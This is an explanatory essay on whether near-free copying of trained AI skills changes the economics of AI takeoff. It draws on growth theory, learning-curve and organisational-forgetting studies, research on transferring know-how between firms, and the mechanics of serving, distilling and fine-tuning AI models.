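# Does near-free copying of learned skills change the economics of AI takeoff?

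## What is being asked, and the basic ideas

A firm that wants a second expert engineer must hire one, usually from another employer, or spend years training one. A firm that wants a second running copy of a trained AI model must find hardware for it, and the copy starts work with all the skills of the first. The question is how this difference affects the economics of AI "takeoff", the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to transformative. Near-free copying might make economies grow much faster once AI can do most skilled work. It might also have little effect if the economy then runs short of chips, electricity, or some kind of work that AI cannot do.

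*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay about companies staffed entirely by AI, argues for a large effect. Firms today struggle to find and train talented people. Once AI systems match Google's best engineers, the essay argues, Google could run a million copies with their judgement and tacit knowledge (know-how that its holder can use but cannot fully write down) intact, limited only by the supply of computation. The essay's author gives this picture a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right. It also rests on the strong assumption that AI can do basically anything a human can.

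### Rival skills and nonrival ideas

Growth economists describe this contrast as one between rival and nonrival goods. A good is rival if one person's use of it keeps others from using it, and nonrival if any number of people can use it at once. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) compared the design for a new product with the ability to add. The design is nonrival because any number of factories can use it at the same time, while the ability to add is rival because it is tied to a human body, and a person cannot be in two places or solve many problems at once.

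Economists call skills of this kind human capital, meaning what a person has gained from education, training and experience. They treat it as rival for the reason Romer gave. Teaching addition to a second person costs as much as teaching it to the first, while a second copy of a blueprint costs almost nothing compared with drawing up the original. Human capital is also lost when its owner dies, unlike a blueprint, a theorem or a piece of software.

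Romer accepted that pure nonrivalry is an idealisation, since a design has to be stored on something physical, such as paper or a disk. But he argued that the theory does not depend on whether copying is free or just very cheap.

Nonrivalry matters for growth because nobody has to duplicate a nonrival input in order to expand. Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no second design. Now suppose that it also doubles the engineering time, to 20,000 hours, and gets a 30-megabyte drive out of it. The firm has doubled all its inputs, and its yearly output of storage has tripled. In symbols, with A for the nonrival inputs, X for the rival ones and λ for any number above one:

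F(A, λX) = λF(A, X), but F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X).

Economists call the second property increasing returns to scale.

Romer called a good excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, by law or by technical means such as encryption. This is separate from whether the good is nonrival, meaning that one person's use doesn't limit anyone else's. Software can be both, and so can an AI model whose developer keeps the file on its own servers.

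People do pass skills on. *Human Capital and Knowledge*, a post Romer wrote 25 years after the paper, describes how, using H for human capital and A for written-down knowledge. A carpenter who knows how to make a right angle from a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 writes the method in a book. Printers can copy the book cheaply, but each reader must turn the text back into a skill in his or her own brain. Romer wrote this process as H → A → H and stressed that both steps are costly. Schools exist to help people with the second step. Builders of early expert systems, programs meant to hold a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules, found the first step much harder than they had expected.

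A trained AI model changes the second leg. Its skills are stored in its weights, the numbers set by training. The weights are a file, and copying the file copies the skills without anyone having to study. For the first leg, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes how digital systems record experts as they work and developers train models on the records. This turns rival human experience into nonrival digital capital, at a speed that depends on how much of the experts' activity the systems capture.

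Weights therefore resemble a design, but they do work only when hardware runs them. Each running process of the model is called a copy, or instance, and it occupies hardware that no other copy can use at that moment. In Romer's terms, the weights belong in A with the disk-drive design, and the chips belong in X with the factory. The chips are unusual because they produce skilled labour, which economists had always counted among the rival inputs.

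### Learning curves

Human skill grows with use, and so does the skill of an organisation. The standard description is the learning curve, the fall in unit cost as a worker, firm or industry accumulates production experience:

unit cost = a × Q^b

Here a is the cost of the first unit, Q is the unit's position in the production sequence, and b is a negative number that sets how steeply cost falls. Instead of b, practitioners usually quote the slope, which is the fraction of the cost that remains after each doubling of Q. The *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, gives the conversion as b = ln(slope) / ln 2. For an 80 per cent curve, b is −0.322.

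If the first unit takes 100 hours, the second takes 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth about 51. The third falls in between, at 70. Each doubling saves a fifth of the remaining hours, but each doubling also needs twice as many units as the last, so most of the gain comes early. The hundredth unit takes about 23 hours. (Actual slopes differ a good deal between products and firms.)

The learning curve formula relates unit cost to cumulative output, but it doesn't show that learning caused the fall in cost. The classic evidence is a 1936 paper by T. P. Wright on the cost of building airframes. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright was careful not to call the result a learning curve. Better tools, a steadier supply of parts and changes to the product can all lower costs as output accumulates, even if no worker learns anything.

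Copying matters because it can change where a newcomer starts. Suppose one firm has built four units on the 80 per cent curve, so its fifth will take about 60 hours. A rival that gains nothing from the first firm's experience will need 100 hours for its own first unit. If all that experience carries over, the rival will need only about 60. Economists use the term "spillover" for learning that one person or firm gains from another's experience. Copies of an AI model share what training put into the weights without any spillover, because they all start from the same file. What a copy learns later on the job does not enter the weights unless somebody updates them. Continual learning is researchers' term for lasting improvement from experience after release.

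### Training compute and inference compute

AI developers buy computation, or "compute", both to create a model (training compute) and to run it (inference compute). *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of AI automation and growth from the research group Epoch AI, treats inference as a cost that recurs with every use. It treats training as a fixed cost, paid once for weights that are nonrival, meaning that many copies of the model can use them at the same time. *Train once, deploy many* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay also published by Epoch AI, notes that developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of graphics chips, while one running instance needs a few dozen.

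A developer who has just finished training a model already owns the chips to run many copies of it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites a 2024 estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies. A model can often do better by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and keeping the best, but this uses more compute per copy, so the same chips can run fewer copies. If each copy needs 100 times the compute, the chips can run only 1 per cent as many.

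Within limits, then, a developer can trade one kind of compute for the other. *GATE* expresses the trade as

C = C_T × ι^(1/m)

where C_T is training compute, ι is the factor by which the developer scales up inference, and m is the number of tenfold increases in inference that replace one tenfold increase in training. Evidence puts m between about 1 and 2. Take a training run of 10^30 operations, a hundredfold increase in inference and m = 2, and the system performs like one trained with 10^31. The trade usually runs out after a few factors of ten, and past that point some tasks stay out of reach for a small model however long it runs. In *GATE*, training compute mainly widens the range of tasks that AI can do, while inference compute mainly decides how many "digital workers" can do them.

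### When one task holds back the rest

The value of a million extra copies depends on what else production needs. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input or task can replace another. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by 1 per cent.

Suppose that output depends equally on two tasks, and that one unit of each gives one unit of output:

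Y = (½x₁^ρ + ½x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

where ε is the elasticity. Copying now raises the amount of the first task tenfold and leaves the second alone. If the tasks are perfect substitutes, output rises to 5.5. With an elasticity of one it rises to about 3.2, and with an elasticity of one half to about 1.8. At one half, moreover, output can never reach 2, even with an unlimited number of copies, because the scarce second task sets a ceiling.

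Aghion, Jones and Jones call production with an elasticity below one a "weak link" arrangement in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. A weak link is a necessary task that improves slowly and so limits total output. Trammell and Korinek (2023) report in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that the economy-wide elasticity between capital and labour today is no higher than one. Their central question is whether and when AI will make machines a close enough substitute for workers to drive growth without human labour.

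### Levels, growth rates and explosions

"AI will boost growth" can mean at least three things. AI might raise output once, after which growth continues at its old rate (a level effect). It might raise the growth rate to a new constant (a growth effect). Or it might cause explosive growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising.

The table shows an economy whose output starts at 100. On the explosive path, the growth rate starts at 2 per cent and rises in proportion to output.

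| Path | Year 10 | Year 25 | Year 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent a year throughout | 122 | 164 | 244 |
| Immediate rise of 20 per cent, then 2 per cent a year | 146 | 197 | 293 |
| 4 per cent a year | 148 | 267 | 584 |
| Explosive, starting at 2 per cent | 125 | 200 | 1,000 |

After ten years, the one-time rise and the doubled growth rate are almost impossible to tell apart, and the explosive path shows hardly any change. By year 45, the three differ greatly. The formula behind the explosive path reaches infinity in year 50. No real economy can do that, so some limit that the formula leaves out must slow growth before then. On other explosive paths, the growth rate rises forever without the path reaching infinity at any fixed date.

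Trammell and Korinek use robots that build robots to illustrate how growth turns explosive. If each robot builds a fixed number of new ones per year, the robot population grows exponentially, at a constant rate that may be very high. If technical progress also raises the number each robot can build, the population might double in the first year and triple in the second.

Copying one skill into every firm that can use it produces a one-time increase in output, which economists call a level effect. For a lasting increase in the growth rate, the copies have to add to something that keeps accumulating, such as machines or ideas.

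### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from modest to transformative effects. People who argue about it often mean different effects, and copying could influence at least three of them.

One question is how fast output grows. That depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution and on the supply of rival inputs, especially hardware.

Another question is how fast capability spreads from the developer that trained a model to the firms, hospitals and government offices that might use it. Copying removes the need to train each new worker, but the copy doesn't come with an employer's private records and habits, and the owner of the weights may choose not to share them. Capability can also spread very fast without changing the long-run growth rate. If every accountant in a country got the same excellent assistant in one month, output might jump and then go on growing at its old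 rate.

Another question is how fast AI improves itself. If copies can do AI research, better AI provides more or better researchers, who then improve AI further. Some writers expect a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with a fixed stock of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between the efficiency and the capability that such research might improve. Efficiency gains let the same chips run more automated researchers. The paper compares these gains to population growth in models where steady progress requires ever more researchers. Capability gains widen the range of research tasks that AI can take over from people. The paper sets a condition for each kind of gain, and the growth rate eventually falls if either condition is not met.

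Self-improvement and faster output growth can also occur separately. In Trammell and Korinek's review, automating the production of goods dramatically raises growth even if people still do all the research, while automating research alone may not.

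## How people and firms learn, forget and pass on skills

The more slowly people and firms learn skills, the more near-free copying matters. If workers learned in days and firms picked up each other's methods in weeks, a model that starts work fully trained would save little time. Researchers have been measuring the speed of human learning for ninety years, mostly in places that keep good production records, such as aircraft plants, shipyards and chip factories.

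### Learning from experience

T. P. Wright, an aircraft engineer, reported in 1936 that the labour needed for an airframe fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the number built. Material costs fell more slowly. Wright credited only part of the saving to workers' practice, which a person carries from job to job. The idea of a learning curve for individuals was already a few decades old, and Thompson notes that military planners had begun applying something like it to whole organisations at least ten years before Wright.

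Learning rates vary across industries. Lapré (2011), in *Inside the Learning Curve*, reports a collection of more than 100 studies in which the slope of the learning curve ranged from 55 to 108 per cent. The slope is the unit cost after cumulative output doubles, as a percentage of the unit cost before. If the first unit takes 100 hours, the eighth takes 17 hours at a slope of 55 per cent and 126 hours at 108 per cent, where costs rise with experience.

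*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) studies how production improved at one assembly plant of a major carmaker. Its data cover about 190,000 cars from one year, with a computer record of several hundred operations on each car and of its defects. The company had just redesigned the model, rearranged the assembly line and moved from individual jobs to teams. The plant's machinery and layout then stayed the same all year, so new equipment can't explain the improvement that followed.

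In mid-August, when the plant first built more than 100 cars in a week, the average car had about 70 defects. Eight weeks later it had about 20, and by the end of the model year about 10. Cumulative output grew a hundredfold in those eight weeks. Defects fell by about 19 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, close to Wright's figure for labour. Inspectors who audited random finished cars recorded a similar fall, so the workers had not just stopped reporting problems. Once Levitt and colleagues allowed for the number of cars built, they found no further improvement with time.

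A second shift started seven weeks after the first, with workers who were new to the line and had trained by watching the first shift for a week. From the start their defect rate was slightly below the first shift's, and over the year it averaged 5 to 10 per cent lower. This suggests that the know-how was not just in the heads and hands of the first-shift workers, because then the newcomers should have repeated much of the early struggle. *An empirical investigation of the microstructure of knowledge acquisition and transfer* (Epple, Argote and Murphy, 1996) had also found that learning carried over to a new shift, at a truck plant.

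Other evidence from the car plant also suggests that most of the know-how was held outside individual workers. Defects rose only a little when more workers were absent. Levitt and colleagues estimate that if absences had stayed as low all year as in a good week, there would have been about 1 per cent fewer defects. The stations with the most defects on one shift also tended to have the most on the other, although different people worked there. Levitt and colleagues conclude that most of the knowledge gained at the plant was in its physical equipment, such as adjusted tools and redesigned workstations, or in the way work was organised. They can't fully exclude the possibility that the first shift taught the second everything in that one week, but perfect teaching would have given the two shifts equal defect rates, and the second shift's rate was lower.

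The plant had much more trouble with new products than with new people. In December it added a second version of the car on the same platform. Defects on that version started high and took four weeks to fall to the level of the first. The plant added a third version in March, which still averaged about 16 defects per car over the last twelve weeks of the year, twice as many as the other two. While the plant was increasing production of the third version, defects on the first, the version most similar to it, rose by almost 30 per cent.

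This weakens the version of the contrast with AI in which every human worker has to learn the craft from nothing. A new worker who joins a plant with already refined methods can match experienced workers within days. But the know-how is tied to that plant and that product, because it lies partly in adjusted tools and working habits, which a carmaker can't send as a file to a factory in another country.

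Assembly work is also a favourable case, because engineers divide it into short tasks that are easy to teach. Surgery is harder to divide. Lapré describes a study by Pisano and colleagues of sixteen hospitals that adopted a less invasive form of heart surgery and learned it at very different rates. Two hospitals that the researchers compared closely differed in how stable they kept their surgical teams, whether the teams discussed each operation afterwards, and how the surgeons coached them. A follow-up study found that hospitals' learning rates varied most for aspects of performance that depend on tacit knowledge.

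Organisations often learn very little from repetition alone. Lapré cites research in which Tucker and colleagues observed hospital nurses dealing with 120 problems at work. In 92 per cent of cases the nurses ignored possible root causes, so the same problem could return the next day. In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hatch and Mowery (1998) traced the learning curve in chip making to deliberate work on raising yields, the share of chips that function. They found that production volume alone mattered only in the more mature processes. A tyre-cord plant ran 62 quality projects over a decade. Those that produced both an explanation of a fault and a tested fix made waste fall faster, while those that produced only an explanation slowed the fall.

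*Learning by Doing*, Thompson's (2010) survey of the field, concludes that long periods of productivity growth generally involve something other than passive learning. Kenneth Arrow, who made learning by doing part of growth theory in 1962, had already remarked that learning from repeating the same problem is "subject to sharply diminishing returns" (quoted in Clement, *Is forgetting a problem?*). In military production during the Second World War, growing experience accounts for only about half of the fall in costs, and a steady trend over time accounts for the rest. So a learning curve partly reflects how much problem-solving a firm did while its output grew. A firm with more problem-solvers might cut its costs without first having to make more units.

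### How fast firms forget

The standard learning-curve formula gives a unit built ten years ago the same weight as one built yesterday. To test for forgetting, researchers let experience decay:

E_t = δE_{t−1} + q_t

Here E is the stock of experience, q is output in the latest period and δ is the share of old experience that survives from one period to the next. If δ is 1, no experience is lost and E is cumulative output. Researchers can estimate δ well only if output falls as well as rises, because a firm with steadily growing output always has plenty of fresh experience.

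Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) applied this idea to the Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. In a famous case of learning, the labour needed to build one fell by 55 per cent between December 1941 and December 1944. Argote, Beckman and Epple found that the yards also lost this knowledge quickly. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog essay on this research, gives their estimates as a loss of 15 to 25 per cent a month. At the higher rate, a yard that stopped building would have 3 per cent of its experience left after a year.

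Benkard (2000) found substantial forgetting in aircraft production too, using labour hours for the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Hours per plane fell at first, then rose again when orders shrank in the later 1970s. An ordinary learning curve can't produce that rise, because it depends on cumulative output, which never falls. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost almost 40 per cent of its stock of experience each year.

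Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the shipyards using data built from original records in the National Archives. The records were detailed enough for Thompson to account for changes in the mix of ships each yard built, try other shapes of learning curve, and examine how forgetting was related to labour turnover. The new estimates of forgetting were much lower than the earlier ones, and the true rate may well be zero.

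Without these controls, an analyst could mistake other effects for forgetting. Suppose a yard moves workers and berths from Liberty ships to another type of ship. Its Liberty output drops, and the remaining Liberty ships may take longer because the yard is focused on the other work. An analyst who counts only Liberty ships will see costs rise as output falls and may attribute this to lost knowledge. The assumed shape of the learning curve can also mislead. In the formula above, if δ is below 1 and output is steady, the stock of experience eventually stops growing, so costs stop falling. But costs may also stop falling because there is nothing left to learn. An analyst who assumes that learning never runs out will mistake such a plateau for forgetting.

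According to the blog essay, which quotes the researcher César Hidalgo, Thompson estimated that knowledge is lost at 3 to 6 per cent a month. An idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year at the higher rate and in nearly two years at the lower.

Later studies differ on how quickly knowledge is lost. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, found that pizza stores lost about half of their stock of knowledge within a month. In the car plant, the estimates of Levitt and colleagues imply a loss of roughly 3 to 7 per cent a week, but adding forgetting to the model barely improved its fit to the data. Egelman, Epple and colleagues (2013), in *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment*, found no forgetting in ten years of weekly data from a maker of high-technology components. The group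 included Epple and Argote, who had found rapid forgetting in the shipyards. The table compares the estimates.

| Setting | Study | Estimated loss of experience | Left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships | Argote, Beckman and Epple | 15–25% a month | 3–14% |
| Liberty ships, archive records | Thompson | 3–6% a month, possibly none | 48–69%, possibly all |
| Wide-body airliner | Benkard | about 39% a year | about 61% |
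| Car assembly | Levitt and colleagues | about 3–7% a week | 2–16% |
| Pizza stores | Darr and colleagues | about half each month | almost nothing |
| High-technology components | Egelman and colleagues | none found | all |

When a firm loses experience, its productivity falls by a smaller proportion. On an 80 per cent curve, losing half its experience sets the firm back by one doubling and raises its unit cost by 25 per cent. After a year without production, Benkard's rate of loss would raise unit cost by about 17 per cent, while the highest rate for the Liberty ships would triple it. The dispute over the shipyards is therefore about whether a long pause raises a firm's costs modestly or wipes out almost all the savings it had gained from experience.

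*On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) used records on both ambulance companies and their individual workers to separate two causes of skill loss: workers' skills decayed when they went unused, and experienced workers left. Turnover had about twice the effect of decay. A stored file of weights doesn't lose skill in either way, so forgetting is one clear difference between human and AI skill. How much that difference is worth depends on which row of the table describes the business. It would be worth nothing in a plant like the one Egelman and colleagues studied.

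### What one firm learns from another

Argote, Beckman and Epple found large spillovers to the Liberty shipyards that opened later, which were more productive from the start than the first yards had been. They also found that once a yard was in production, it gained nothing measurable from what other yards went on to learn. Thornton and Thompson (2001), however, studied several ship designs as well as several yards and found that spillovers were a significant source of productivity growth.

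The pizza stores give a cleaner test of what stops knowledge from spreading, because they sold the same products under the same brand but had different owners. Darr and colleagues followed 36 stores from one franchise in south-western Pennsylvania, with 10 owners among them, for a year and a half. Lessons passed between stores with the same owner but not between stores with different owners. Kalnins and Mayer (2004), in *Franchising, ownership, and experience*, offer an explanation based on the kind of knowledge involved. A franchisor writes down what it learns, so its lessons should be useful everywhere, while an individual owner's experience stays tacit and includes many local details, so it should be useful mainly nearby.

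Competing chip makers learned more from one another than the pizza stores did. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) used quarterly data on each firm's shipments of seven generations of DRAM, the standard computer memory chip, between 1974 and 1992. Learning in this business mostly means a better yield, since a maker may have to throw away 90 per cent of its output early in a chip's life but less than 10 per cent later. They found that costs fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling of experience. A firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one more, and it learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. Experience with one generation of chips helped little with the next.

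Even at a ratio of three to one, a firm can gain more experience from its rivals' production than from its own, because together they make many more chips. If each rival chip counts as a third of one of its own, a firm with a tenth of world output gets 0.1 units of experience from its own production and 0.3 from its rivals'. Its total is 0.4, compared with 1.0 if all know-how were shared. On an 80 per cent curve, its unit cost is then about 34 per cent higher than it would be with complete sharing. Without any spillover it would be 110 per cent higher. By this rough calculation, ordinary leakage between competitors had already removed about two-thirds of the firm's cost disadvantage, and perfect copying would have cut its remaining costs by about a quarter. That is a valuable saving, but much smaller than an isolated firm would get.

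### What it costs to transfer and imitate

Teece (1977) asked companies what they had spent on transferring technology, whereas spillover estimates infer transfer from production data. He studied 26 projects, mainly in chemicals, oil refining and machinery, in which multinational firms moved a manufacturing technology to another country. He excluded buildings and equipment and counted only the cost of passing on the knowledge, which included engineers' time for exchanges before and during the project, training, and start-up losses while the new plant got its process working. These costs averaged 19 per cent of the project total and ranged from 2 to 59 per cent. Firms spent less when they had transferred the technology before, and when it was older and other firms had mastered something similar.

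In Teece's cases the owner of the technology was trying to help, whereas Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) studied rivals who had to work things out for themselves. They compared the cost of imitating 48 new products, in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery, with the cost of developing the originals. On average, imitators spent about 65 per cent as much as the innovators and took about 70 per cent as long. In roughly one case in seven, imitation was no cheaper than the original innovation. This was more often because the innovator had know-how that others could not easily reproduce than because of patents, which explained little of it.

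These percentages overstate how much of the cost would disappear if knowledge were free to copy. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner included pilot plants, equipment and the cost of starting production and marketing in the cost of imitation. A rival who knew everything the innovator knew would still have to pay for most of that. Teece's figure is closer to the cost of knowledge alone, and it suggests that know-how accounts for about a fifth of the total cost of a typical project when its owner is willing to share it.

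### Passing skills on inside a firm

A method that works well in one department can fail to reach another department of the same company, and competition and secrecy can't explain why. Szulanski (1996) surveyed people involved in 122 attempts to transfer a successful practice inside eight companies. In these data, problems with the knowledge itself and with the relationship between the two sides mattered more than motivation, which managers often blame, for instance when they say that departments hoard what they know or reject anything "not invented here". The receiving unit often lacked the background to absorb the practice, the people who already used it often could not tell which parts made it work, and the two units often found it hard to work together. The data come from questionnaires, so they show what participants believed about the obstacles.

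The tyre-cord company ran into some of this trouble when it copied its "model line", a production line that served as a learning laboratory and whose projects consistently reduced waste. The copies at other plants fell short of expectations. According to Lapré, they left out two conditions of the original success: managers' support, and a team with knowledge of enough different departments to solve problems that spanned them.

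Sandvik and co-authors (2020) studied individual workers in a sales call centre by randomly pairing agents for a few weeks. In some pairs, agents filled in worksheets about their difficulties with calls and met to ask each other for advice. In others, agents received a bonus that depended on the pair's joint sales. The structured meetings raised agents' sales by more than 20 per cent on average, and the gain was still there 20 weeks after the experiment ended. The bonus alone also raised sales, but only while it lasted.

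The agents could teach each other useful skills within weeks at very low cost, but most had not done so despite sitting in the same building. The main obstacle seems to have been that people didn't ask. Reluctance to share seems less important, since paying agents to care about their partner's results had no lasting effect. Both this experiment and Szulanski's survey suggest that the incentive problem inside firms is smaller than an economist might expect. AI's advantage is also smaller than the raw skill gap between workers would imply, since part of that gap exists only because nobody has arranged for the workers to talk to each other.

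### Why transfer is costly

Tacit knowledge is the obstacle to passing on skills that researchers mention most often. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who popularized the term, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced machinist can feel that a cut is going wrong, and a good nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before any measurement shows it. Neither could write instructions that would teach a beginner to do the same. A learner has to practise such skills alongside someone who has them and can correct mistakes.

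Even in science, where people publish their methods in detail, written accounts may not be enough to pass on a skill. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. None got one to work from published descriptions alone, and all those that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser. The descriptions were accurate, but the people who wrote them did not know which details a newcomer would get wrong.

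People could often write down their unwritten knowledge but have never had a reason to, so it isn't tacit in this strong sense. The call-centre agents, for instance, could explain what they said to hesitant customers once a colleague asked. Such knowledge is easy to pass on once somebody has collected it. It is hard to say what share of skill belongs to each kind, and the studies above mostly infer tacitness from the difficulty of transfer.

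Teaching in person also takes the teacher away from other work. Defects on the first shift at the car plant ran about 15 per cent above trend during the three weeks while the second shift was building up speed. Levitt and colleagues suggest that the plant may have moved people who had been solving first-shift problems to the new shift. Engineers' time was also a large part of the costs that Teece measured, and it comes from the people whose skills are scarcest.

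Incentives matter more between firms than within them. A chip maker has good reason to hide how it raised its yield, and a worker who teaches a competitor's staff earns nothing from it. But employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Irwin and Klenow describe a common belief in Silicon Valley that engineers who moved between companies brought production experience along. Staff turnover therefore spreads know-how through an industry, but the firms that people leave lose some of it and must pay to train replacements. Turnover doesn't necessarily slow a firm's own learning, though. Lapré reviews a study of 27 regions of the Dutch postal service in which regions with more temporary staff learned faster.

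The last difficulty is that no two sites are quite alike. Hatch and Mowery found that some of what chip engineers learn while developing a new process applies only to the factory where they developed it, so the firm in effect loses that knowledge when it moves production elsewhere. The work can also vary too much within a single site. At the components factory, Egelman and colleagues found that productivity fell when buyers asked for more custom versions of the same product. What the workers had learned about the main product family also did not measurably help with the factory's other, quite different products. A perfect memory of one factory would not have solved these problems, because the workers needed to know about a different place or product.

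### Where transfer is quick

In some settings people already pass on know-how so fast that copying could improve on them only slightly. The second shift at the car plant is the most striking example, and the components factory is another. The factory made five generations of its main product, and Egelman and colleagues found that it transferred knowledge rapidly from older to newer ones. Running several generations at once even raised productivity. Irwin and Klenow found the opposite for memory chips, where firms had to learn to make each new generation largely afresh. How much knowledge carries over therefore depends on how much one generation of a product has in common with the next.

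Know-how can also spread between distant plants. Irwin and Klenow quote IBM engineers who said that a yield improvement at one plant was "immediately shared" within the company. Engineers from its plants at Sindelfingen in Germany and Burlington in Vermont regularly compared the causes of faulty memory chips, and yields rose at both. But Irwin and Klenow also cite an author who thought that know-how in the Japanese chip industry moved only partially between plants, because yields depended on local conditions. In Japan, the state-owned telephone company NTT gave other firms its designs and production technology for two generations of memory chip at little cost.

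Plain information spreads even faster. In 1985, Mansfield reported from a survey of 100 American firms that rivals generally learned the detailed nature and operation of a new product or process within about a year. A rival that knew how a product worked might still need a lot of time and money to make it.

In most cases where skills transferred quickly, the recipients already had nearly everything they needed. The second shift used the same tools on the same line, and the IBM plants made the same chip with staff who could measure and compare each source of loss. Firms can create such conditions deliberately, at some expense. Under its "Copy Exactly!" policy, Intel builds new chip factories to match the one where it developed the process, down to small details of the equipment, so that the same settings will work in both.

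## How an AI skill is copied and what each copy costs

An AI developer can make matching AI workers by copying a file, so the price of each additional copy depends mainly on the hardware that runs it. Intel, by contrast, makes its chip factories match by using the same equipment in each one.

### From training run to running copies

Training adjusts a model's weights, which the developer then saves as a file. The file includes skills that nobody can put into words, which *Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025) calls "machine-tacit knowledge".

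The file is large but easy to move. The Chinese company Moonshot AI lists 2.8 trillion weights for its Kimi K3 model in *Kimi K3*, and stores them at four bits each. Thunder Compute, a cloud-computing company, puts the total at roughly 1.4 terabytes in its guide, also titled *Kimi K3*. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer that in about 19 minutes. Anyone can download the equally large successor from Moonshot AI's page *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*.

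An operator next loads the file into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. NVIDIA's GB300 chip holds a little under 300 gigabytes, so five of them could hold Kimi K3, with almost no memory left to run it. According to Thunder Compute, Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for commercial service. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, the short piece of text a model reads or writes. But the weights it uses change from token to token, so the whole file has to stay in memory and the chips must constantly exchange data.

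One loaded file can then serve hundreds of users at once. To write the next token, the chips move weights from memory to their processors, and a single pass produces a token for every user. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the timing for Kimi K2.6, an earlier model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips. Suppose that B users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. Once B is above about 100, a full round takes

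t = max(869 + 0.5B, 1.5B) milliseconds.

Almost all of the 869 milliseconds is spent moving the weights, which all the users share. With 100 users a round takes 0.92 seconds, and with 870 it takes 1.3 seconds, so the rack does nearly nine times the work in 42 per cent more time. Beyond 870 users the processors are fully busy, and each new user slows down the others. After allowing for losses seen in real tests, Epoch AI estimates that a rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second.

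Each user's session is a copy in the economic sense, although all sessions use the same loaded weights. While a rack has room, another copy needs only a share of its memory and processing time. Once the rack is full, the next copy needs another rack. Long tasks fill racks sooner because the system keeps a record of everything each session has read. When each request contains 25,000 tokens, as is typical for AI coding agents, the rack has no spare capacity left at 130 users.

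Most customers pay by the token and never handle the file. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists that model's price as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic charges twice as much for Claude Opus 5.5.

### Distillation, add-ons and skill files

Copying a model's weights copies all of its skills, but the copy needs hardware big enough to run that model. Developers can use other methods to move a skill into a smaller model or add one to a model they already run.

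Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits using the probabilities that a larger one gave to each possible answer. They left every 3 out of the small network's training examples. After they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the larger network's probabilities for images of other digits, such as an 8 that looks a little like a 3.

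Developers usually distil a language model by training another model on its written answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its reasoning model R1. R1 has 671 billion weights and solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in a mathematics contest. A student model with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9 per cent. The 32-billion-weight model solved only 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

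A student model falls furthest short of its teacher on tasks with few training examples. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers imitated its style well enough to impress human raters but improved little on tasks the examples did not cover. Generating 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost about $40,000 at Kimi K3.1 Pro's price, and the developer must also pay to train the student. A company can distil a rival's model without seeing its weights.

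A fine-tuned add-on leaves the original weights alone and stores a skill as a small correction to them. In *LoRA* (2021), Hu and colleagues took a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, trained two thin matrices B (d × r) and A (r × d), and ran the model with

W′ = W + BA.

In GPT-3, d is 12,288, so W contains 151 million numbers. With r = 4, B and A together contain about 98,000. The add-on for GPT-3 took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model, so a firm could keep add-ons for a hundred tasks on one disk and load whichever it needed. But an add-on fits only the model it was trained for, so the firm must train a new one when it changes models. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that add-ons usually fell short of full retraining in programming and mathematics, although the models kept more of their other abilities.

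Written instructions are the simplest way to copy a skill. In 2025 Anthropic introduced a format for "skills", which are folders that contain a text file of instructions and sometimes small programs. The model first reads only a skill's name and a short description, then reads the rest when a task requires it. No training is needed, and models from different companies can use the same file. At $2 per million tokens, reading 5,000 tokens of instructions costs one cent.

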